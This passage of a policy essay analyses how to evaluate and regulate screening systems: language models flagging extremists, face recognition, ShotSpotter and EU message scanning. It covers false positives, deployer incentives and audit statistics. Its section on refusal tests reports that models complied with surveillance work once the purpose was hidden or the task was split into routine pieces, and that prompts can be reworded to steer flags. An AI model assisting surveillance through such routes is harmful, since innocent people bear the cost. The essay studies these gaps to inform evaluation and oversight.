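Capability evaluations work fairly well for biological weapons, because an attacker whose model gets a crucial step wrong ends up without a weapon. When a screening system makes a mistake, it harms the person flagged rather than the deployer.

### A list of 50,000 names

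Suppose an evaluator tests a language model as a screening system for violent extremists and finds a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. In a city of a million people with 100 targets, the model would flag 60 targets and 49,995 other people. Precision is 0.12%, and the evaluator reports that the model doesn't work.

An indifferent deployer sees a list of about 50,000 names that contains 60 of the 100 extremists. A random list of that length would contain five. If finding a target is again worth $10,000, the list is worth using as long as each flag costs less than about $12 to handle, so the deployer could use the $1 AI reviewer but not the $100 human analyst.

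The second premise therefore fails when the deployer can easily act on flags and other people bear the harm. It also fails when the deployer profits from errors, as Michigan's unemployment agency did. Low capability still lowers the risk when mistakes seriously harm the deployer, and a weak model finds fewer of the people a government actually wants to find.

### What to measure instead

The deployer chooses the threshold, so an evaluator should report results at every threshold. The table shows results for the same model in the same city, assuming that the scores of targets and non-targets follow bell curves of equal width.

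| False positive rate | Targets found | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85 | 199,980 | 0.04% |
| 5% | 60 | 49,995 | 0.12% |
| 1% | 33 | 9,999 | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 12 | 1,000 | 1.2% |

No threshold produces trustworthy flags, yet the model's AUC would be 0.91, far above a typical pretrial tool's. Many language models answer yes or no without giving a score, but an operator can still lower the threshold by telling the model to flag anyone who might conceivably fit. The operator can also ask ten times and flag everyone the model picks at least once. If the ten answers were independent, this would raise the false positive rate from 5% to 40%. The model's answers about the same person will be highly correlated, so the actual increase would be smaller.

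Cost and speed determine how many people a deployer can screen. Suppose a city has one million residents, each resident's posts come to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and the model costs 10 cents per million tokens. Screening the whole city then costs $500. A person who spent five minutes on each file would need about 42 working years.

There is some evidence that people who build surveillance tools will settle for a small model. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned because their users were working on a social media monitoring tool. According to the users' sales material, the tool looked for calls to attend human rights demonstrations and passed them to the Chinese authorities. The model mentioned most often in the code was Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that anyone can download. The builders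 may have chosen it because it runs on their own computers, where no provider can watch them. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anybody used the tool.

An evaluator should also check whether the model flags the same people when the wording of the request changes. If a request for "violent extremists" and a request for "people with violent extremist views" each produce 50,000 names, but only 20,000 appear on both lists, most of the names on each list depend on the phrasing. An operator who wants a particular person on the list could keep rewording the request until that name came up. Stable flags aren't necessarily accurate, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

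Language models make the target especially easy to redefine. The NSA's analysts needed the phones of known couriers to train SKYNET, whereas a language model's operator can replace "threats of violence" with "criticism of the government" by editing a sentence. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025) used language models to estimate the ideology of political and news content from a few examples, and warned that others could misuse such methods for surveillance or censorship. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that models could identify forum users' political alignment even from posts that weren't about politics. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers pooled several posts by the same user.

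Political opinion is also much easier to screen for than extremism because it is common, so a model that is very poor at finding extremists may be quite good at finding opposition supporters. The model in the example has a likelihood ratio of 12. If it recognised opposition supporters equally well, and half the city supported the opposition, 92% of its flags would be correct.

Unlike face recognition software, a language model can write a paragraph explaining why someone looks dangerous. Evaluators can test how persuasive these explanations are by giving reviewers a set of false flags, half of them with the model's explanation, and comparing how many they uphold in each half. Suppose a system correctly flags 60 targets and falsely flags 50,000 other people. If reviewers uphold 95% of the correct flags, and 5% of the false ones when they see no explanation, 57 targets and 2,500 other people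 remain. If they uphold 30% of the false flags when they see the explanations, 15,000 other people remain and precision drops from 2.2% to 0.4%. A well-written explanation may also be enough for an official who has to record a "reasonable suspicion" on a form.

Finally, an evaluator should test whether the model refuses to do the work at all.

### Tests of refusal

Few published evaluations measure how well language models perform as screening systems. Most of the recent work tests whether a model will help with surveillance, and doesn't measure how many of the resulting flags would be false.

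*The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five models on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of authoritarian governments and companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But when Hall asked for routine changes to software whose code made its authoritarian purpose clear, such as fixing a bug in a social credit database, which GPT-5.4 did, all five complied almost every time. Newer models have since replaced these five, and other AI models scored the responses, so the exact rates matter less than the gap between the two kinds of request.

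Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested ChatGPT on OpenAI's public website between March and May and got a rather different result from Hall's. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests (60%). It explained how to run face recognition on 500 cameras at once and wrote a program to find the most influential members of a Telegram group. The results probably differ partly because many of these requests could have come from an ordinary engineer, while Hall's direct requests made their purpose clear. The website also didn't disclose which model was answering. Hussain chose the prompts to cover a wide range of surveillance tasks, so 60% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps real users with surveillance.

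A deployer can avoid many refusals by leaving out the purpose of the work or splitting it into routine pieces. An evaluator should test the same task with its purpose stated, with it hidden, and with it implied by the surrounding files.

A high refusal rate isn't always a good sign either. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political requests and found that the strictest weren't the hardest to get around. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than an otherwise identical one about a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse when the request would help people act together, even in peaceful support of the government. A model like this might score well on caution because it refuses to help protesters, but still be willing to help the police who watch them.

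Refusals protect people only if the deployer has no easy alternative. In a February 2026 report, OpenAI noted that malicious users may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

### Better accuracy, worse outcome

Finding violent extremists is a legitimate aim. Suppose instead the targets are 1,000 people in the city who peacefully oppose the government, and the police have room to detain 1,000 people. The weak model flags 600 opponents and 49,950 others. If the police pick at random from that list, they detain about 12 opponents and 988 bystanders. A much better model, with 99% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.01%, flags 990 opponents and 100 others. The police can then detain about 908 opponents, because precision has risen from 1% to 91%.

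The police wrong 1,000 people in both cases, but the better model lets them lock up nearly the whole opposition, while sparing almost 900 bystanders. If the police had room for everyone on the list, the better model would also cut the number of detainees from about 50,000 to 1,100. Accuracy can therefore reduce one harm while increasing another, but the better model would still score higher on a test that measures only accuracy.

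Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* argues that a system that caught every violation would do a less visible harm by preventing some changes in what society accepts. Same-sex relationships and recreational cannabis were once both illegal and widely considered immoral, and they became accepted partly because some people broke the rules and showed others that nothing terrible followed. This is a prediction about systems that mostly don't exist yet, and the essay says they have no real precedent. It also lists uncertainty among the causes of self-censorship, so an erratic system could frighten people into censoring themselves too.

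An evaluator therefore has to ask whether the target is legitimate before asking how accurately the system finds it, because accuracy can't make up for an illegitimate target.

### Too unreliable, or wrong in principle

Developers restrict surveillance uses both on principle and because the tools make mistakes. OpenAI's bans rest mainly on principle. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports that OpenAI banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The proposed tool would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people, a category the proposal didn't define. Another banned user wanted project plans for a "probe" to scan social media for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. OpenAI's stated objection was to authoritarian control,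 which would apply even if the tools never made a mistake.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar request for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send risk notifications. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. These reports show what some would-be deployers ask for and how loosely they define their targets, but not how common such requests are, because OpenAI can report only the cases it catches and publishes only some of those.

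In February 2026, Anthropic used both grounds to explain why it would not let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". His main objection to the weapons was that current AI is "simply not reliable enough", and he accepted that they might one day prove critical to national defence.

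An objection based on unreliability no longer holds once the model improves enough. A developer that won't let police screen a city only because the model would flag 50,000 innocent people has no objection left when a new version flags 50. The objection can even fail without any improvement if the deployer stops searching for extremists and starts searching for members of a political group that makes up half the population, because a much smaller share of the people flagged would be flagged by mistake. But an advantage of this kind of objection is that both sides can settle it with a test.

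Amodei's objection to surveillance gets stronger as models improve. He pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. In a CBS interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said such surveillance "was just never useful before the era of AI." His principle protects Americans, but Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and a false positive does a foreigner just as much harm. A company can also drop its principles more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

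### Anthropic and the Department of War

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from military systems within 180 days.

The department argued partly that elected governments have the authority to make the laws that limit surveillance. Hall quotes Hegseth accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The department was also concerned about depending on Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that officials worried the company could change the model's safeguards. They also doubted that the software would keep working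 when they needed it, citing an Anthropic executive who had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad.

Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation and that, as far as he knew, the two restrictions had not held back the military's use of Claude. He argued that because the law had not caught up with AI, a promise to follow it gave Americans too little protection. In a brief supporting Anthropic, two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), described how much data the department and other agencies already collect.

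The department and Anthropic disagreed about who should set the limits while the law lags behind the technology. The department's demand for the right to every lawful use doesn't show that it was planning mass surveillance. It has the better claim to democratic authority, but "any lawful use" protects the people flagged only as well as the law does. Anthropic's restriction could protect them before the law does, but only until the department found another supplier.

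The courts have divided over the department's response. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that the legal definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a developer that restricted the same use because its model was unreliable might be no safer from designation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in late November, in *The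 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court probably would.

### Would this condemn every classifier?

Someone could object that every classifier would fail an evaluation that assumes the worst about the deployer, because a sufficiently callous deployer can do harm even with a spam filter. Hall raises a similar concern about refusals. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from a repressive government or an ordinary public office, and a model that refused everything open to misuse would be useless for most legitimate work.

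The objection is right about evaluations that treat the worst deployer as certain. An evaluator can instead weigh how likely an indifferent deployer is against how much harm it would do. Suppose a careful deployer would get $50 million of benefit from a system, and an indifferent one would act on 50,000 false flags. If each flag leads to a bag search that does $20 of harm, the total harm is $1 million, and releasing the system is worthwhile unless the chance of an indifferent deployer is above 98%. If each flag leads to months in jail and $100,000 of harm, the total is $5 billion, and a 1% chance of an indifferent deployer is enough to outweigh the benefit. A spam filter passes this test easily because losing an email rarely does serious harm.

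The evaluator should also count only the harm the model adds. A government willing to arrest anybody can pick names at random, and a keyword search may already give it a list as long and as inaccurate as the model's. The model adds harm if it screens people whose posts nobody had time to read, or gives each arrest a written justification that a judge will accept.

Those estimates are easiest to make when the evaluator knows the deployer and what will happen to the people flagged. With a general-purpose model, the evaluator usually knows neither. Reporting results separately for each consequence of being flagged, such as a bag search, a frozen bank account or an arrest, would at least let a developer permit some uses and not others.

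## Deployment standards that bind a deployer who does not value accuracy

A deployer that doesn't mind flagging innocent people may still mind paying a fine or losing permission to run its system. Deployment standards tie these penalties to something a regulator can observe. The deployer will look for the easiest way to comply, which may be to make fewer mistakes or just to change how it counts them.

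### Limits on errors

The College of Policing suggests a limit of one false flag per 1,000 passers-by. This caps the false positive rate, which is a loose standard when targets are rare. The Metropolitan Police's cameras flagged so few faces in the first eight months of 2026 that the force would have met the limit even if every flag had been false. Its system at Oxford Circus in February 2020 would also have met the limit, although seven out of eight flags were false.

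A ceiling also allows more errors when the deployer screens more people. In the city of a million people, a ceiling of 0.1% allows 1,000 false flags each time the deployer screens everyone, or 12,000 a year if it does so monthly.

A floor on precision limits the share of flags that are wrong, but precision is an average, so a deployer can offset weak flags with strong ones. Under a 10% floor, a deployer in the city can flag the 200 people with a 20% chance of being a target and then add 250 of those with a 2% chance, which brings the average down to 10%. The extra flags catch five targets and 245 innocent people. A regulator can prevent this by applying the floor to each group separately, which amounts to choosing the deployer's threshold. The floor should also depend on what happens to the people flagged, since a 10% floor would prohibit airport bag searches.

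A yearly cap on false flags limits the total harm however many people the deployer screens. It also gives an indifferent deployer a reason to want accuracy. With a cap of 1,000, each false flag uses up one of the 1,000 allowed, which the deployer could otherwise have used to look for a target among the people with a 2% chance of being one. If finding a target is worth $10,000 and AI review costs $1 per flag, avoiding one false positive is worth about $200 to the deployer with the cap, compared with $1 without it.

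All these limits depend on who decides which flags were false. Texas counties that treat an unanswered letter as proof that a flag was correct could report high precision for a bad system. A deployer that sets its own target can also lower it, as Homeland Security did with its accuracy target for SAVE. Capping all flags, true or false, avoids disputes over which were false because a regulator only has to count them, but it also restricts a system that is always right.

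### Paying for false flags

Suppose the deployer must pay damages D for each false flag. It then flags someone when

p × V > k + (1 − p) × D

which is the same as

p > (k + D) / (V + D)

If D equals the harm h, this is the threshold of a deployer that counts the harm. Damages can therefore make an indifferent deployer behave as if it cared, provided everyone it wrongly flags receives them.

Most people who are wrongly flagged won't be compensated. Some never find out about the flag, and others can't prove the mistake or afford a lawyer. If only a share r of them collect damages D, a false flag costs the deployer r × D on average. For that cost to equal the harm h done by a false flag, damages have to be h / r. When each false flag does $1,000 of harm and one victim in 20 collects, that means $20,000 per successful claim.

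The table shows what an indifferent deployer with $1 AI review would do in the city if it obeyed each standard and counted honestly.

| Standard | Targets found | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 51,610 |
| Damages of $1,000, one victim in 20 collects | 70 | 1,630 |
| False positive rate of at most 0.1%, one screening a year | 57 | 1,000 |
| At most 1,000 false flags a year | 57 | 1,000 |
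| Precision of at least 10% overall | 45 | 405 |
| Precision of at least 10% in every group | 40 | 160 |
| Damages of $1,000, every victim collects | 40 | 160 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Even badly enforced damages remove about 97% of the false flags. Flagging one of the 50,000 people with a 0.04% chance of being a target is worth $4 to the deployer, so an expected bill of just over $3 per false flag is enough to stop those flags. The remaining false flags are harder to remove because the deployer will keep flagging people with a 2% chance of being a target until the expected bill exceeds about $200.

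Damages also give a deployer a reason to hide its false flags, because it can halve its bill either by halving those flags or by halving the share of victims who find out about them. Larger awards strengthen both incentives, so damages work much better alongside a duty to tell people that a system flagged them. A fixed payment to everyone whose flag turns out to be wrong would bring r closer to one without giving a few claimants 20 times their loss. If a city treasury pays the claims while a police department sets the threshold, D may still be zero for the department.

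Takáts's fee applies to every report, so no one has to identify the false ones. A fee of $999 per flag would raise this deployer's threshold to 10%, because it adds to k. But the deployer would also pay it for correct flags.

### A target that false alarms help to meet

New York's police pay for ShotSpotter, a network of more than 2,000 sensors that listen for gunfire. When the software picks up a suspicious sound, an employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, has less than a minute to decide whether it was a gunshot. If the employee thinks it was, the company alerts the police, who send officers to the scene. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, examined how the contract measured the vendor's performance.

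The contract set a target of 90%, using this formula:

performance = alerts / (alerts + shootings the sensors missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts every alert as a success, including those set off by fireworks, so false alarms raise the score. In February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed or dismissed 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts set off by motorbikes would have raised its score to 90% without detecting any more gunfire.

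The vendor also had a financial reason to report doubtful sounds. If it fell below the target in a borough for two months of a quarter, it owed the police a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees, but it faced no penalty for false alarms. The audit doesn't show that the vendor sent extra alerts on purpose, but an unsure reviewer had the same reason to send an alert as a bank has to report a doubtful customer.

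In the first half of 2023, ShotSpotter scored above 90% in all five boroughs, but officers confirmed a shooting after only 8% to 13% of alerts. In June, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 shootings (13%), established that 47 alerts (5%) were unfounded, and couldn't confirm or rule out a shooting in the other 771.

ShotSpotter's precision that month was therefore between 13% and 95%. An unconfirmed alert can still be real, because people can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive, without anyone finding a shell casing. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) says false positives send officers out "nearly 87 percent of the time", but that figure counts every unconfirmed alert as false.

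The vendor replied that the audit focused on the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. The police also rejected confirmed shootings as a measure and argued that ShotSpotter gets officers to victims sooner. The auditors found that in June 2023 officers reached the scene 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after an emergency call about shots outdoors. The police think the real advantage is larger because people hesitate before calling. A faster response could save lives, but the contract's target didn't measure response time.

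The audit measured the effect of false alarms mainly in police time. Officers spent about 427 hours in June on alerts that they didn't confirm. The audit didn't estimate the harm to someone walking past when armed officers arrive expecting a gunman. Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, found that ShotSpotter sent officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods far more often than to mostly white ones. Part of the reason is presumably that the police installed the sensors where shootings were most common.

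The auditors advised the police not to renew the contract without a more thorough evaluation. The police refused, saying that there was no time for one and that losing the system might endanger the public. They said they were open to a better performance standard, but that nobody had proposed one. In February 2025 the comptroller sent the renewal back because it contained an unauthorised extension and lacked legal approvals. His office can reject a contract only on procedural grounds, so the false alarms did not affect the decision.

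A better contract would charge the vendor for unfounded alerts as well as missed shootings. The city would still have to decide how to treat alerts that nobody can confirm, which were 82% of the total in June 2023.

### What regulators demanded of Rite Aid

Rite Aid apparently measured almost nothing about the software it used to search for shoplifters, whereas ShotSpotter's contract specified the wrong measure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the pharmacy chain over its use of the software. The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy. That vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid then ran a pilot without measuring false positives, expanded to more stores, and later switched to a second vendor without seeing any test results.

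The company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and many of the pictures they added were blurred or badly lit. Staff were supposed to record the outcome of every flag, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they did not do so for about two thirds. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, the reaction of the media and customers. In terms of the threshold model, the company considered the consequences for itself and left out h.

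Rite Aid could have seen that something was wrong without a sophisticated test. One picture that staff uploaded in the Bronx in May 2020 produced more than 1,000 flags by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Another produced more than 900 flags in five days, across more than 130 stores.

Rite Aid settled, though it denied wrongdoing and said it had stopped using the software more than three years earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Rite Aid's proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years*. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans the company from using face recognition for five years and sets conditions for using it afterward, as well as for any other biometric surveillance of customers.

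Rite Aid must test such a system before launch and at least once a year, under conditions that "materially replicate" real use, including what staff do with the flags. It must measure how often the system is wrong by checking flags against other evidence, such as identity documents, and look for differences by race, sex, age and disability. Staff must record whether each flag was wrong and what they did about it. Every month, the company must remove pictures that have caused two or more wrong flags. It must normally notify people when it adds them to the list or takes harmful action against them because of a flag, and it must investigate their complaints.

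The strongest condition in the Rite Aid order is that the company may not run a system without reliable scientific evidence that its flags are likely to be accurate. A deployer that measures nothing will never be caught exceeding an error limit, but under this condition it would have to switch the system off.

Rite Aid could still formally comply with the order without ensuring that its system is accurate. The order sets no numerical threshold for "likely to be accurate," and Rite Aid conducts the tests itself and sends its risk assessments to its own board. The order came after the company had used face recognition for eight years, and it binds no other retailer. The FTC regulates businesses, so it couldn't impose the same conditions on a police department.

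### When a flag is enough

Some standards restrict what the deployer may do with a flag rather than limit the error rate. For example, the NYPD's rule is that a face match is only a lead. If the deployer needs independent evidence before a flag can have serious consequences, a system with low precision does much less damage.

An indifferent deployer can satisfy a rule requiring independent evidence with evidence that adds nothing. The Fargo detective's note about hair and build, for example, only repeated the software's comparison of appearances. Requiring a reviewer's signature is no better unless the reviewer can catch the software's mistakes, which they often can't. A stronger rule would list what counts as independent, such as phone records, bank records or physical evidence, and require officers to record that evidence before an arrest. Judges could enforce the rule by refusing to issue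 a warrant without such evidence.

American law is much more permissive about drug-detection dogs, whose alerts alone can justify searching a car. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed a Florida Supreme Court decision that had required prosecutors to produce records of the dog's performance in the field, including how often it had alerted when officers found no drugs. The US Supreme Court held that courts can generally rely on a dog that has passed a genuine certification or training programme, although the defendant may challenge the dog's reliability.

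Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a drug dog's field records can mislead in two ways. They don't show the drugs the dog missed, and an alert that looks like an error because the car had no drugs may be a correct response to a lingering smell. In a controlled test, the trainer knows where the drugs are.

That is a good argument for using controlled tests to measure sensitivity and the false positive rate, but precision also depends on the base rate. Suppose a dog alerts to 90% of cars with drugs and 5% of cars without. If half the cars in the test contain drugs, 95% of its alerts are correct. On a road where 2% of cars contain drugs, only 27% of its alerts are correct. An alert to a lingering smell also puts the driver through a search that finds nothing. Since prosecutors don't need field records to defend a search, police have little reason to keep them.

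### Publishing error rates

A deployer that doesn't care about the people it flags may still care about its reputation. The European Union relies partly on that concern to regulate companies that scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse and for grooming, in which adults approach children to abuse them. EU privacy law would otherwise restrict the scanning, but a temporary law allows companies to do it voluntarily if they keep errors to a minimum and publish the number and rate of false positives every year.

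The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) compiles what they supplied.

| Company | How it calculated its error rate | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Flags that reviewers rejected, divided by all flags | 1.14% | 0.54% |
| Meta | Items restored, divided by items acted on | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| LinkedIn | Account actions reversed, divided by appeals | 0% | 0% |
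| Yubo | Share of grooming flags on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |
| Microsoft | Not enough data to calculate a rate | None | None |

These figures can't show which company makes the fewest mistakes. Google's figures cover only its software for recognising known images. LinkedIn's 0% comes from zero reversals and zero appeals. Yubo, a social app for young people, has the worst figures, but they cover only new images and grooming, which are much harder to detect than known images.

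Meta calculates its 0.32% error rate by counting every item as correctly flagged unless the user appealed and won. In 2023, users appealed about 254,500 of the 3.6 million items Meta had acted on, and Meta restored 11,600, or 4.6% of those appealed. If the items that users didn't appeal were wrong equally often, the error rate would be 4.6%. The true rate is probably in between, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

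The Commission also mentions tools with a false positive rate as low as one in 50 billion. At that rate, the 21 billion items Microsoft processed in the two years would have produced less than one false flag, yet the company reversed decisions connected with 34 items. Those decisions may have come from a different tool, or from accurate matches to images that should never have been on the list.

The Commission issued a standard reporting form in November 2024, but none of the companies used it for that year's figures, saying it had arrived too late. The Commission called this a failure to comply, but the companies remained free to scan.

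The Commission found the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the scanning is proportionate, but added that nothing indicated the rules were disproportionate. It had good evidence of benefits, since the authorities identified thousands of children and companies removed millions of images. But the companies haven't reported comparable error rates, so finding no sign of excessive errors means little.

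The rules then expired on 3 April 2026 while governments and the European Parliament argued over a replacement. AFP's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they would keep scanning. Arab News' article of the same title reports that the Commission declined to say whether that would break privacy rules. A threat to withdraw permission is weak if companies keep scanning after the permission has expired.

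The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records that governments adopted the reinstated rules on 23 July, eight months after the Commission reported that it lacked data. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* notes that the rules run until 3 April 2028 and exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

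Most of these companies probably aren't indifferent to false positives, because wrongly accusing customers of child abuse is bad for business. If even they supplied figures that nobody could compare, an indifferent deployer could easily do the same. To make disclosure useful, a regulator would have to specify the numerator and denominator of each rate, and stop any company that doesn't supply the figures from scanning.

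### Duties on vendors and agencies

A vendor usually knows more about its software than the deployer does, so a law can require the vendor to reveal the software's error rates. The EU's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which include many used by police, border guards and welfare agencies. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the vendor must state in the instructions. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and overrule it.

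Wernick and colleagues call the Act's accuracy conditions vague and object that the Act preserves the secrecy around police systems. A vendor could report accuracy measured on clear photographs, at a threshold its customers never use. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as policing and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

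Telling the deployer about errors does little good if it doesn't want to know. Rite Aid's second vendor labelled each flag a "probable" match and advised discretion, but staff still threw people out. A vendor has more influence if it controls the match threshold or can cut off a customer that doesn't record outcomes, but it may lose the sale to a less demanding competitor.

Government buyers also fail to record problems they have found. The US disaster agency FEMA told a vendor about weaknesses in a model that had trouble telling types of dwellings apart, but didn't document them, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Other officials could therefore buy from the same vendor without knowing about the weaknesses.

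The main AI rules for US federal agencies come from a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Before using "high-impact" AI, an agency must test it and assess its effects. The agency must then monitor the system, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements is supposed to stop using the system.

An indifferent agency can avoid these requirements in two ways. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with serious effects, so the agency can describe its flags as one input among many. It can also have its own chief AI officer waive a requirement on the ground that it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer has to report waivers to the budget office, but the agency still decides whether its own need outweighs the safeguard.

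### Justifying the purchase, or banning it

Kimery (2026), in *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting*, describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND that would require security agencies to justify their need for biometric identification, digital identity or AI systems before acquiring them. A need test can stop a system whose target is illegitimate, which no limit on errors can do. It also comes before the agency has spent millions on the system and has a reason to defend it.

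Any agency can appeal to public safety in general terms, so the strength of this test depends on who reviews the justification. A useful justification would define the target, estimate how many targets there are, and specify what the agency will do to the people flagged. An outsider could use this information to calculate the likelihood ratio the system needs, and could cite the original definition if the agency later widened it.

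A ban is the easiest standard to check, because an inspector only has to find the system, not count its errors. But a ban also gives up the system's benefits. The Metropolitan Police's cameras lead to far more arrests than known false flags, so a ban would sacrifice a lot to prevent those errors, though privacy may be a better reason for one. Banning Michigan's automatic fraud findings would have lost the public very little, because nearly all of them were wrong.

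A deployer that wants to get around a ban will look for gaps in its wording. The AI Act forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime "solely" from profiling or personality traits, so a police force can try to avoid the ban by adding one more fact to the profile. The FTC's ban on Rite Aid's use of face recognition closes that gap by covering any system used "in whole or in part" for surveillance, regardless of how much a human is involved. It also bars the company from using face recognition through an intermediary. But it applies only to shops, pharmacies and retail websites, so it doesn't cover Rite Aid's warehouses.

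## What an independent auditor can measure

Someone outside the deployer must count errors for any limit on them to work. An auditor who can open the files behind 400 flags can measure precision well enough for most purposes. Measuring the false positive rate takes far more trials, and counting missed targets is almost impossible unless the auditor supplies the targets.

### How many flags are wrong

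To measure precision, the auditor draws a random sample of flags and establishes the truth of each one. If 88 of 400 flags are wrong, or 22%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 400) ≈ 0.04

so the true share is probably between 18% and 26%. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how many flags the system has produced. An auditor who checked a random 400 of SAVE's 28,635 flags would know its national error share to within about four points. At an hour per name, that is ten weeks' work for one person.

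Establishing whether each flag was correct is the hard part. Suppose the auditor shows that 88 flags are wrong and 252 are correct, but can't trace the people behind the other 60. The share of wrong flags in the sample is then 22% if all 60 were correct and 37% if none were. A bigger sample would leave this range about as wide, because roughly 15% of the extra people would be untraceable too. The auditor can narrow it only by looking for the missing people through other records or home visits, so following 400 cases to the end is better than sending 4,000 letters. Without that work, the range can be too wide to be useful, as it was for ShotSpotter's alerts and for the flagged voters in Denton County who never replied.

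Supporters and critics of face recognition have each reported only the end of the range of possible error rates that suits them. Fussey and Murray (2019) studied the London force's early use of live cameras in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. According to Davies (2019), they had access to six of the ten trials and judged eight of 42 matches correct with "absolute confidence". Davies also reports that 81% of the people flagged were innocent, a figure that counts the other 34 matches as false. Big Brother Watch saw police do the opposite, sometimes recording a flag as true although no officer had stopped the person.

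The Federation of American Scientists points out that face recognition software is often more accurate than people. Fingerprints or identity documents are therefore better evidence of whether a face match is correct than a second look at the two photographs.

### How often the system flags innocent people

The same sample gives the false positive rate if the auditor knows how many people the system screened. But a new system has no flags to sample, and the auditor can't find out whether some live flags were correct. In either case, the auditor can run known non-targets through the system and count how many it flags.

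A very good system may make no errors during an audit even if its true error rate is above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − f)^n, or roughly e^(−nf). This drops to 5% when nf reaches about 3, so an auditor who sees no errors in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an auditor needs 3,000 trials without an error. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000.

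Even an acceptable system will often fail a test that allows no errors. If a system's true error rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 300,000 trials. The auditor would have to run several times as many trials to tell this system apart from one that breaks the limit.

A test this large is practical for a record check, because a computer can run 300,000 names overnight, but a camera test would require people to walk past the cameras 300,000 times. The names used to test a record check have to resemble the population the system will screen. An auditor who tested SAVE on 300,000 citizens born in the United States would find almost nothing wrong with it, because its false flags fall mostly on naturalised citizens.

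### The targets nobody found

The language model in the earlier example flags 60 of a city's 100 violent extremists and about 50,000 other people. If investigators look only at the people flagged, they will find only those 60 extremists, and the model's sensitivity will appear to be 100% instead of 60%. This is called verification bias, and it affects any deployer that checks only its own flags.

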